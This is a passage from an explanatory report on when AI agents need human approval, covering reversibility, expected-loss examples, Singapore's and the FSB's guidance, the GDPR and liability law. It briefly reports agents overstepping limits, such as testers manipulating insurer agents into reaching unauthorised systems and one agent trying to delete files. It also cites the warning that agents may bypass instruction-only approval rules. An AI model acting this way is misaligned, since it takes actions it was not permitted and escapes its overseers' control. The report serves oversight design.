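Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone saved that state in full, the person or agent undoing the action can put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

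Disclosure fails the third condition. If the agent emails one customer's address to another, deleting the sent message doesn't make the recipient forget it. Similarly, if the agent publishes a file, restoring it on the shop's computer doesn't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

Some actions can't be undone because someone else controls the result. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while trying out a booking system. When asked to undo this, it couldn't give the person their place back.

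Researchers disagree about how reversible a sent email is. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats it as an action the sender can compensate for with a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi put a message intended for outsiders in their least reversible class. Both can be right, depending on the mistake. A correction will usually fix a wrong delivery date if the customer reads it before staying home from work to wait for the delivery, but it can't make a leaked address private again.

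*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation for actions that have no compensating action. Knowing which actions these are would help the reviewer. *POLAR* (2026) works out the steps for undoing an action and shows them before anyone approves it, so a reviewer can check whether the recovery plan is realistic.

### One deletion, three safeguards

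The effect of these safeguards on the need for approval depends on how often they work. Let $u$ be the chance that someone notices a mistake in time and successfully undoes it, and $K$ the cost of doing so. With $p$ and $L$ as before, the expected loss from an action becomes

$$p\,[\,uK + (1-u)L\,].$$

We can compare three versions of the deletion from the live database, which has a 0.1% chance of a mistake that would cost $200,000. In the first, there is no backup. In the second, the software saves a snapshot just before the deletion and keeps it for 30 days, and the owner has tested that she can restore it. We assume that someone notices 90% of mistakes within that time, and that restoring the data and re-entering recent orders costs $1,000. In the third, the accounts stop working at once, but the software keeps their data for 24 hours before erasing it. We assume that someone notices 70%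 of mistakes within those 24 hours, mostly because customers can't log in, and that reactivating the accounts costs $200.

| Safeguard | Expected loss per deletion | Saved by asking, if the owner catches 60% | Saved by asking, if she catches 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | $200.00 | $120.00 | $28.00 |
| Tested snapshot, kept 30 days | $20.90 | $12.54 | $2.93 |
| 24-hour delay | $60.14 | $36.08 | $8.42 |

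The snapshot removes about 90% of the expected loss, more than the owner's approval does at either catch rate. But in every row, asking her still saves more than the $1 it costs, assuming that her chance of catching a mistake beforehand doesn't affect the chance that someone notices it afterwards. For a smaller mailing list whose loss would cost $5,000, asking would save $3.00 without a backup, but only 84 cents with the snapshot and 98 cents with the delay. With either safeguard, the agent could therefore delete entries from that list without asking.

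Testing the snapshot matters because if an untested backup works only half the time, the expected loss from the live deletion rises from about $21 to about $110. The agent also must not have permission to delete the snapshot or shorten the 30-day period.

The delay relies on customers noticing that their accounts have stopped working. If the software instead left the accounts active for 24 hours and only sent the owner a notice, customers would notice nothing wrong, and she would have to find the mistake by reading the notice. If she caught 30% of mistakes this way, the expected loss would be about $140.

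### Noticing in time

Of the $20.90 expected loss that remains with the snapshot, $20 comes from mistakes that nobody notices within 30 days. Raising the chance of noticing from 90% to 99% would cut the expected loss to $2.99. Asking for approval instead, if it catches 60% of mistakes, would cut it only to $8.36. The owner could set an alert for any sudden drop in the number of active accounts. She could also keep snapshots longer if the privacy risk is acceptable, but not indefinitely, because they preserve data that the shop may have promised to erase.

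Noticing a mistake doesn't guarantee that anyone corrects it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model analyse 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In most runs, the agents were answering research questions. In 72% of the runs, the agents' record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. These figures make self-correction look rarer than it is, because the sample excludes runs in which an agent fixed its mistake and then succeeded.

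Restoring the agents' own saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. Similarly, if the shop owner restores the 640 accounts while the agent still takes "unused" to mean "old", the agent may delete them again, so she should pause it and correct the instruction first.

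## Official rules and guidance that tie approval to what an agent does

So far, the shop's owner has made her own rules about when the agent must ask. Governments and regulators have begun to advise on the same question, mostly for larger organisations. They also tend to start from what an action could do. Some also consider how independently the agent acts, and most let each organisation decide which actions are serious enough to need a person's approval.

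### Singapore's four degrees of human involvement

Singapore's framework for agentic AI gives guidance to organisations that build or buy agents. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and presents it as a collection of current best practices. The framework calls for human approval at "significant checkpoints", such as high-stakes and irreversible actions. Each organisation decides which of its agents' actions qualify.

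The framework separates an agent's action space from its autonomy. Autonomy depends on how much the instructions leave to the agent's judgement and how closely a person is involved. In IMDA's example, one software agent has more autonomy because it can search and read any file on its own, though it can't change anything. Another has a larger action space because it can browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure.

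IMDA then describes four degrees of human involvement. They would give the owner very different amounts of work on the shop's busy day, which has 300 summaries, 80 replies, 10 refunds and one deletion.

| Degree | When a person must approve | Approvals in the shop's day |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | 391 |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment | 11 |
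| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount | 1, plus any refund above the amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit the actions later | 0 |

The 11 requests in the second row are based on the assumption that a reply to a customer isn't a significant step. The guidance also supports the opposite reading, because IMDA's example of an agent whose actions are hard to reverse is one that emails people outside the organisation. An owner who read it that way would approve the replies too, and would have 91 requests instead of 11.

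To choose a degree, an organisation first assesses risk, which IMDA treats as a function of impact and likelihood. Autonomy counts only towards likelihood, so if an organisation multiplies the two, an agent that can do almost no harm stays low-risk however independently it works. Access to outside systems counts towards both, because the agent can leak data to another company and pick up malicious instructions from what it reads there. Version 1.5 added another factor, the use of agents that an outside party provides or runs, because the organisation may see and control less of what they do. The shop's owner, who bought her agent from a vendor, should therefore assume a somewhat higher chance of error than a firm that built the same agent itself.

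IMDA counts human involvement as part of autonomy, and autonomy as a source of risk, which could lead to circular reasoning. An organisation could lower an agent's risk rating because a person approves its actions, then use the lower rating to justify dropping the approval. The framework's table of risk factors mostly avoids this problem because it defines autonomy only as whether the agent chooses its own steps or follows a set procedure. That narrower definition is better for deciding how much approval an agent needs.

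The middle tier at Dayos, the software company discussed earlier, works much like "Agent and human collaborate". It covers 30% of internal IT requests, such as repairing a failed connection between two systems. The agent reads the logs, identifies a probable cause and writes up a fix, but a qualified engineer has to sign off before anything runs. Even in the lowest tier, which has no engineer in the loop, the employee who made the request confirms the agent's proposal, and a reviewer later audits a sample of the agent's reasoning.

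IMDA's case study on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people direct through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack, recommends enforcing approval requirements in the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a requirement that exists only in its instructions. IMDA also advises organisations to test the requirement before deployment by attempting actions that the agent shouldn't be able to take. The shop's owner could do this in a few minutes by telling the agent to delete a dummy account and checking whether she receives an approval request.

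For agents that read untrusted material, IMDA refers organisations to draft guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency on "taint tracing", or mapping how untrusted data can move through a system. The map would help the owner decide where to require approval. Customer emails are untrusted, so a route from the mailbox to the refund tool should have a check, though a route from her own instructions may not need one.

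### What changed in the Financial Stability Board's practices

Banks have their own guidance from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters. The FSB published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* as a draft for comment on 10 June 2026 and in final form on 15 October. The tenth of the document's 12 practices concerns human oversight.

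The June draft gives two reasons for an agent to stop and ask: an action is high-risk, or a step lies outside the scope that people originally gave the agent. A step can be outside that scope without being high-risk, as when a bank's agent that answers questions about mortgages looks up a customer's savings balance without needing it. The FSB draft also tells firms to watch for this kind of drift, such as an agent that opens more customer records than its task requires.

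For payments, especially with customers' money, the draft lists several controls. A firm can require approval from one or two people for transactions above "a certain value". It can deny the agent direct access to the payment system, so that a person has to execute each payment, and it can keep an audit trail. The FSB names no figure for the threshold, so each firm decides how much protection the approval rule gives. A single figure would be unlikely to suit both a small savings bank and a clearing house.

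Requiring two people to approve an action prevents fewer errors than it seems to if they influence each other. A $200,000 transfer with a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $200. One approver who catches 60% of errors reduces this to $80, and a second, equally accurate approver who checks independently reduces it to $32. But if the second approver checks less carefully after seeing the first signature, and catches only 20% of the remaining errors, the expected loss is $64. The second approval then saves $16 instead of $48, so a bank should have each approver decide before learning the other's decision.

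The draft also describes forms of oversight other than approval. In the "human-in-command" form, a person decides how much autonomy a system gets and sets its limits. The FSB considers this form suited to highly autonomous systems such as agents. In "AI-in-the-loop" oversight, software monitors the AI and people respond to its alerts, which may become necessary as a firm uses AI for more things. A "kill switch" can stop a system completely or return it to human operation in stages.

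The final text puts more weight on approval. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. Such a trigger can be a value threshold, but it can also take account of who receives the money and whether the bank could get it back. These broader triggers are harder to check, because an auditor can quickly establish whether every payment above $10,000 had two approvals but needs judgement to decide whether a bank chose sensible risk triggers.

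The intensity of oversight still depends on more than consequences. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report on the final text, lists the materiality and risk of each use, the system's autonomy and complexity, and how well people can explain how it works. The draft's tenth practice named the same five factors. Neither account ranks them, so two banks could weigh them differently. One might watch a chatbot closely because it works alone all night, while another might give more attention to a simple program that releases payments one at a time when an employee tells it to.

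The FSB's final text also drops the draft's suggestion that firms with growing numbers of agents adapt their human-resources controls to treat them as "synthetic employees". The comparison has some use, since agents need something like the identities, managers and spending limits that employees have. But it suggests that an agent with a good record also has good judgment. An agent that has processed a thousand invoices might still pay a million-dollar invoice for paper clips, which a clerk with the same record would probably query. The final text instead warns, as CNA reports, that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

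PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning from the final report that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. Unlike a clerk, an agent could gain the ability to move money as soon as someone connects a new tool. A bank therefore needs to reconsider an agent's approval triggers each time it connects a tool, even if the agent's job description stays the same.

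DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) includes a case study of a large life insurer. Testers found that they could manipulate the insurer's agents into trying to enter systems the agents weren't authorized to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The insurer learned this before real customers were involved, which is a good argument for the tests that the practices recommend. The case also shows why a list of approved purposes isn't enough, because deleting files was presumably not on it.

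DIGIT notes that the practices are voluntary and not binding international standards. But the law firm Skadden wrote in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) that the draft was likely to influence supervisory practice, since it brings together what major financial regulators already expect. A bank that sets no triggers breaks none of the Board's rules, but it might have to explain the omission at its next inspection.

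### Who should set the threshold

Financial firms asked the Board to leave the details to them. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, wanted the text to remain principles-based and warned against turning the practices and case studies in it into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). JPMorganChase supported practices proportionate to an AI system's use and impact. The firms have a point, because a bank knows better than an international body which of its payments are unusual.

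However, the bank also pays for the reviews, and may not bear the whole cost of a mistake. Under the earlier rule, asking is worthwhile when $pLd > c$. If the bank bears only a share $s$ of the loss and its customers bear the rest, a bank that considers only its own costs will ask when

$$s \times p \times L \times d > c.$$

With a 1% error rate, a 60% catch rate and a cost of $1 per review, the threshold is $167 when the bank bears the full loss. It rises to $667 when the bank bears a quarter of the loss, although the total harm from a wrong payment is the same. A bank that values its customers' trust would set the threshold below $667, but a regulator who lets firms choose their own thresholds should at least ask whose losses they counted.

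Foveal Risk Advisory, a consultancy, raised a related objection to the draft. It said the practice on human oversight covers only how an institution monitors its own agents, and not what happens when an agent's action affects a customer's payment rights. The draft does mention "contestability", meaning ways for people to appeal an AI system's output, but its example is a refused loan rather than a payment the customer never wanted.

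Ramasamy, an individual respondent, proposed setting the limit more concretely with "Action Authority Envelopes", which are technically enforced boundaries on what an agent may do alone. Actions outside the envelope need approval first. The bank would then ask which of an agent's actions need human oversight, rather than whether the agent has it. This is close to a consequence-based rule, provided that the boundaries are based on the effects of actions and not merely on job titles.

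Ramasamy adds that any sub-agents an agent creates while it runs must inherit its envelope. This could mean that each sub-agent gets its own copy of the limits or that they all share the original ones. If the shop's agent may refund $2,000 a day and creates ten helpers, the helpers could refund $20,000 a day with separate limits but only $2,000 between them with a shared one, which is surely what the owner intended. The response also points out that components with low individual risk can together produce a high-risk action, so a firm should assess the authority of the whole system. An envelope doesn't do this by itself, because the stranger who changed an email address and then requested a password reset could stay inside it both times.

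### Checking the people who approve

Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework added monitoring of override rates and response times to its measures against automation bias. The FSB draft similarly tells firms to investigate cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. It also covers cases where people override the agent so often that its behaviour probably doesn't match what the firm wants.

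The experiments on reviewers showed that an acceptance rate alone can't separate careful approval from careless approval, and small samples make the problem worse. Suppose 1% of an agent's requests are wrong, and a reviewer catches half of those and accepts everything else. She refuses one request in 200 on average, but the chance that she approves 200 in a row is 37%, so a run that long is no reason to suspect her. For 1,000 in a row, the chance falls below 1%. At ten requests a day, a firm would need 100 working days to see such a run, and by then an inattentive reviewer could have approved about ten harmful actions.

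The FSB draft is stronger on the conditions in which people review requests. It defines meaningful oversight as requiring enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and suggests that firms reward the quality of oversight decisions in their performance measures. It also says that staff who took no part in designing a system should monitor it after deployment. A firm can check these arrangements without waiting for errors. For example, it can see that a bonus for clearing 100 requests an hour discourages careful review.

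### Relaxing approval and tightening it again

The 2026 Singapore Consensus would let developers relax approval requirements for reliable agents, but it is a statement of research priorities and is not binding. The FSB draft asks firms to define triggers for moving between forms of oversight, based on performance measures or user requests. These triggers can restore approval requirements as well as remove them.

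The refund example shows why the second direction matters. After 720 refunds of $400 without an error, the owner could reasonably conclude that fewer than one in 240 was wrong, and stop asking. The highest plausible error rate after $n$ actions is about $3/n$ with no errors and $4.7/n$ with one. One error among the 720 refunds would therefore raise it to one in 153, which is too high, and she would need about 420 more refunds without another error before relaxing the rule.

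Dayos instead plans to reconsider whether its agent may take some of the riskiest actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective in real environments. This approach is more promising for rare, drastic actions because the shop's owner can test a monitor or a backup as often as she likes.

### Laws about effects on people

Some laws tied human review to consequences before anyone wrote guidance for agents, but they cover effects on people, not actions in general. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

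The right has exceptions. An organisation may use such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly agreed. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still state their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. So Article 22 doesn't always require an approval step. A lender's agent may in some cases refuse a loan by itself, as long as the applicant can have a person review the refusal.

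Article 22 covers less of what the shop's agent does than the owner might expect. Refusing a $40 refund is unlikely to affect a customer significantly enough for the article to apply. Emailing a customer's address to a stranger could do real harm, but it isn't obviously a *decision* about the customer, and other parts of the GDPR deal with leaks. Deleting the database is the most consequential thing the agent can do to the shop, but it also fits the article poorly.

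Article 22 also applies only to decisions made "solely" by automated means. European data protection authorities have said that an organisation can't avoid it just by having an employee click "approve", because the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The article may therefore cover an agent that only makes recommendations, when people nearly always follow them.

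In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an organisation could rely on contractual necessity even if a person could have made the decision instead. The proposal kept the test of legal or similarly significant effects.

The US federal government uses a comparable test for its own AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, provide suitable human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt these practices, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive them in particular cases.

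The phrase "principal basis" makes the American test depend less on whether a person signs the decision. If an agent recommends stopping someone's disability payments and an official agrees after a quick look, the recommendation may still be the principal basis for the decision, which would make the use high-impact. Using the same agent to book the official's meetings would not be high-impact. But the agency classifies each use in advance, and the classification doesn't set the points at which the agent must stop for approval. The agency therefore has to translate "suitable human oversight" into specific approval steps itself.

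### The triggers compared

M-25-21 comes closest to a rule based only on consequences, but it also depends on how heavily a decision relies on the AI system. Singapore's approval checkpoints are based on consequences too, but they are part of a risk assessment that considers autonomy. The Board's practices openly combine the two, and Article 22 applies only when a decision has a serious effect and lacks meaningful human involvement.

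| Text | What calls for a person | Who sets the threshold | Binding? | Does the system's independence count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA, version 1.5 | High-stakes or irreversible actions | The organisation | No | In the risk assessment, as a source of error |
| FSB draft, June 2026 | High-risk actions, steps outside the agent's scope, transactions above a set value | The financial firm | No | Yes, in how intensive oversight should be |
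| The Board's final practices, October 2026 | Risk-based conditions that the firm defines | The financial firm | No | Yes, in how intensive oversight should be |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Points that depend on risk, reversibility and sensitivity | Developers | No | No, but proven reliability does |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Legal or similarly significant effects on a person | The regulation, as courts interpret it | Yes | Yes, the decision must be solely automated |
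| M-25-21 | Legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety | The memorandum, as each agency applies it | Yes, for federal agencies | Only in that the output must be a principal basis |

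## Who pays when a consequential action goes wrong

Most guidance on approval is voluntary, but courts must still decide who bears the loss when an agent does harm. Their decisions also affect oversight beforehand, because a firm that never pays for its customers' losses has little financial reason to prevent them. The law can tie liability to consequences through *negligence*, which requires a firm to take more care when more is at stake and makes it pay only if it took too little. It can also impose *strict liability*, which makes whoever runs a dangerous kind of system pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were.

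### Care that rises with the stakes

The best-known formula for negligence comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, and sank with its cargo. Hand compared the burden of precautions, $B$, with the probability of an accident, $P$, times the loss it would cause, $L$. An owner who fails to take a precaution is negligent if $B < PL$.

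Few precautions prevent every accident, so economists usually compare the cost of a precaution with how much it reduces the expected loss. The rule is the same as before, $pLd > c$, except that $L$ now includes what other people lose.

Suppose a stranger asks the shop's agent to change the email address on a customer's account. If one in 500 such requests comes from an impostor and each takeover costs the customer $900, the expected loss is $1.80 per request. The agent could ask for confirmation from the old address, which would stop 80% of impostors and cost the shop 20 cents per request, mostly for helping customers who have lost access to their old mailbox. Confirmation would prevent $1.44 of the expected loss, so leaving it out would be negligent under Hand's test. The owner could also review every confirmed request herself, but each review would cost $1 and, if she caught 60% of the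 remaining impostors, prevent only another 22 cents of loss. Reasonable care therefore requires the confirmation but not the human review.

Courts seldom make such calculations. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, a policy brief on liability for agents, explain that courts judge reasonable care partly by industry standards, best practices and guidance from policymakers. Documents such as IMDA's framework could therefore matter in a lawsuit even though they are voluntary. Legal advice for American companies on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, recommends approval "stop points" for actions that affect consumers, create meaningful financial exposure or are hard to undo. According to the same advice, monitoring, logs and a way to pause the agent can help a company show that it acted responsibly.

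Negligence law fits agents less well for two reasons. A firm must guard only against harm it could reasonably foresee, but developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate the outcomes their agents produce (Herbosch, 2025, *Liability for AI Agents*). The injured person also usually has to prove carelessness, which is difficult when the other side holds the logs.

Strict liability avoids the argument about whether the shop took enough care. The shop would also pay for the takeovers that get past the confirmation, which cost 36 cents per request on average. It would still use the confirmation and skip the review, because that remains the cheapest option. But suppose letting the agent change addresses is worth 50 cents per request to the shop. That is more than the 20 cents it costs the shop under negligence but less than the 56 cents it costs under strict liability, so under strict liability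 the shop would do better to handle address changes some other way.

### The European Parliament's proposal of 2020

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) proposed strict liability for high-risk AI systems and fault-based liability for the rest. Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution had no legal force, because Parliament was only asking the European Commission to propose a law.

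The draft defines high risk as an autonomous system's significant potential to cause harm that is random and beyond what people can reasonably expect. How significant that potential is depends on how severe and how likely the harm is, how autonomously the system makes decisions, and how and where people use it. Severity covers the number of people affected and the total value of the damage. Oddly, the draft lists reversibility under likelihood, although being able to restore a database doesn't make its deletion any less likely.

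The Commission would keep an exhaustive list of high-risk systems and critical sectors, so courts would not apply this definition case by case. It would review the list at least every six months. The shop's agent would probably not be on the list, since the draft gives a sales demonstration in a small shop as an example of a setting that does not expose unknown members of the public to danger.

The operator of a listed system would have to carry insurance and would pay for harm even if it had acted with due diligence, unless the harm came from force majeure. Compensation would be capped at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage or for significant immaterial harm that causes a verifiable economic loss. People harmed by the same operation of the system would share the maximum. For example, if a listed agent damaged equipment worth €10,000 at each of 400 firms,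 the total loss would be €4 million, but the firms would share €1 million and receive €2,500 each. Because the operator would cover only a quarter of the loss, it would have less reason to prevent it. Caps make insurance easier to price, but they reduce the incentive for care most when an action affects many people at once.

For a system not on the list, the draft presumes that the operator was at fault. The operator can escape liability by proving that it chose a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the available updates. It owes more care when the possible damage is greater or more likely, much as in Hand's formula. An operator cannot excuse itself by saying that the system acted autonomously, whether or not the system is on the list.

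### What the EU adopted instead

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that was milder than the Parliament's draft. It would have kept fault-based liability but made it easier to obtain evidence and to prove that a fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and formally withdrew it later that year, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). National law therefore still governs questions of fault.

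The argument has since resumed. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act in October 2026, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets duties and fines, and a fine goes to the state rather than to the person who lost money. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) points to recent incidents in which agents caused harm during testing, before they had been sold.

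The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) did become law, replacing rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects and treats software and AI systems as products. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer (ActuIA's *Agents IA*, 2026). Manufacturers also stay responsible for later defects while they control the software, including defects caused by an update, continued learning or a missing security patch (Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape*).

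The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An older product may also be covered if it is later substantially modified or updated, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Member states had until the same date to write the directive into national law, and most were late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reports that about two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished, 12 other countries had started and 13 had reported no significant progress. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*). These delays matter to customers because a directive doesn't bind private companies directly. In a country that misses the deadline, a court can only interpret existing national law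 in line with the directive, as far as that law's wording allows.

Even where the directive applies, it covers few of the losses the agent could cause in the shop. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data that they don't use for work. The owner has no claim under the directive if the agent deletes the customer database, which is business data, or transfers $40,000 to the wrong supplier, which is a purely financial loss. She would have to rely on her contract with the vendor, which may limit damages to a few months' fees. A customer whose address the agent leaks would have to claim under the GDPR instead.

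The directive therefore covers losses based on their type and who suffers them, not their size. It takes some account of reversibility, because someone who can restore lost files from a backup at no cost may not have suffered a loss that the manufacturer must pay for.

The directive has no special rule for human approval, so its general rules apply. For example, a father asks an agent to free up space on the family computer. The agent requests permission to "remove duplicate files", he approves, and it deletes 12 years of photographs. The agent is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a misleading approval request could well help show that it was defective. If the photographs were the father's, a court could reduce his claim if it found that he was careless in approving the request. If they belonged to his adult daughter, his approval would not reduce her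 claim, because a third party's contribution doesn't lessen the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Either claimant would still have to persuade a court that the photographs had monetary value.

Proving a defect should become easier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer that keeps no useful record of its agent's actions may therefore be worse off than one whose logs show a mistake.

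### How payment law makes the party that skips the check pay

European payment law deals with the monetary losses that the product directive leaves out, and has linked approval to liability for years. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), banks and other payment providers normally have to apply *strong customer authentication* when a customer makes an electronic payment. The customer proves her identity with at least two of three things: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (a phone), and something she is (a fingerprint). For an online payment, the provider must also show her the amount and the recipient, and tie the authentication to both.

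A provider may skip the check for an online payment of up to €30 if the customer's unchecked payments since her last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The provider chooses which limit to use. These limits solve much of the earlier problem of small refunds, because a thief who makes repeated €30 payments will face a check before taking €200.

Larger payments can be exempt if the provider has a good record. For online card payments, the size limit for an exemption depends on the provider's fraud rate, measured as a share of the money it handles.

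| Highest exempt payment | Highest permitted fraud rate | Fraud rate × payment |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 13 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 15 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 5 cents |

The last column is roughly $pL$, the expected loss if nobody checks. The regulators let larger payments go unchecked only where fraud is rarer, so the expected loss never exceeds 15 cents. A provider loses the exemption if its fraud rate stays too high for two quarters in a row.

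If a payment was unauthorised, the provider normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. A customer who lost her card may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if she was grossly negligent. But if her provider didn't require strong authentication, she bears nothing unless she acted fraudulently. If the merchant or its provider failed to accept strong authentication, it has to compensate the customer's provider. So whoever decides to skip the check also pays if the payment turns out to be unauthorised. A provider that bears the whole loss has no reason to set its approval threshold too high, whereas the bank in the earlier example did, because it left most of the loss to its customers.

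This arrangement works well against thieves but less well for a customer's own agent, because the refund rules depend on whether she *authorised* the payment. If she tells an agent to buy a desk lamp and then approves €180 for a floor lamp without looking closely, she has authorised the payment and will have to take the matter up with the shop or the agent's vendor, not the bank. If she gives the agent her banking password to let it pay without her, the bank may argue that she failed to keep it safe. If she instead authorises a merchant in advance to take payments, without agreeing to an exact amount, she has eight weeks to reclaim a payment that was higher than she could reasonably have expected. That right would be useful for payments made by agents too, since people often give an agent a goal without fixing a price.

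The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation, on which Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. It strengthens refunds for customers deceived by fraudsters posing as their bank. The Commission's original proposal had no separate rule for payments by AI agents, and the impersonation refund doesn't help customers whose agent has misinterpreted their instructions. Banks are therefore setting their own terms. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses. That position has some basis in American law, under which a transfer is generally not "unauthorized" if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, but it is unsettled whether software counts as such a person.

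### Contracts and excuses in the United States

American contract law settled early that software can commit its user to a deal. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. Australia has a similar rule, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). So if the shop's agent orders 400 lamps from a supplier's agent instead of 40, the owner can't escape the contract just because nobody approved the order.

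Section 10 gives more protection to a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software. Suppose a customer types 100 lamps instead of 10, and the shop's agent accepts the order without giving her a chance to prevent or correct the error. She can avoid the order if she promptly tells the shop, follows reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and hasn't used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms. A screen that shows "You are ordering 100 lamps for $4,000" therefore protects the shop as well as the customer, because she can't use section 10 once she has had a fair chance to correct the number.

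This protection covers only errors made by individuals, so it doesn't apply to the owner's 400 lamps. She would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which offers much less protection. As people begin to use agents to shop for them, fewer errors may qualify, because the agent will often be the one that made the error.

Some firms have tried to blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

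California has ruled out a similar argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault, so the statute doesn't create strict liability. The shop's owner, for example, could still show that she had required confirmation from the old address, or that the vendor's update had disabled that requirement.

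### When less control means less liability

Soder and colleagues would base liability mainly on autonomy. They start from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which separates the "user-in-charge" of a self-driving car from the authorised company behind it. While the car drives itself, the company is responsible for offences such as speeding. The user still has other duties, such as ensuring passengers wear seat belts. Under a 2018 act, the insurer first compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to wait for the companies to resolve their dispute.

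Soder and colleagues sort agents into five levels of autonomy and would move liability from the user to the developer as the level rises. At levels 1 and 2, the user would bear most of the liability. At level 5, where the agent decides and acts with minimal human input, developers would bear more, and strict liability might be appropriate. They are less definite about the middle, saying in one place that responsibility starts to shift at level 3 and in another treating users as in charge up to level 3.

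The argument for this approach is that people should answer for what they can control. The approach also gives developers a reason to build in approval steps, since an agent that needs sign-off for transactions would face a less demanding standard than one that doesn't. However, it ignores differences in consequence between agents at the same level of autonomy, so a fully autonomous agent that tidies a photo library would be in the same class as one that trades shares. The British act offers little evidence on how well this works, because self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads when Soder and colleagues wrote.

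Basing liability on control can also discourage people from exercising control. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who warns that an operator could avoid liability by failing to control its agent. Soder and colleagues recognise the same danger and would keep users responsible for choosing carefully which agent to deploy. Kolt instead proposes dividing liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it.

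A developer, by contrast, may be tempted to add a great many approval requests, whether or not anyone can answer them well, because this is the cheapest way to reduce its legal risk if approvals keep liability with the user. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) points out that when no human supervises an AI system, claims go to its provider or user. Adding a supervisor gives both the victim and the firm someone else to blame.

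### Should an approval click move liability?

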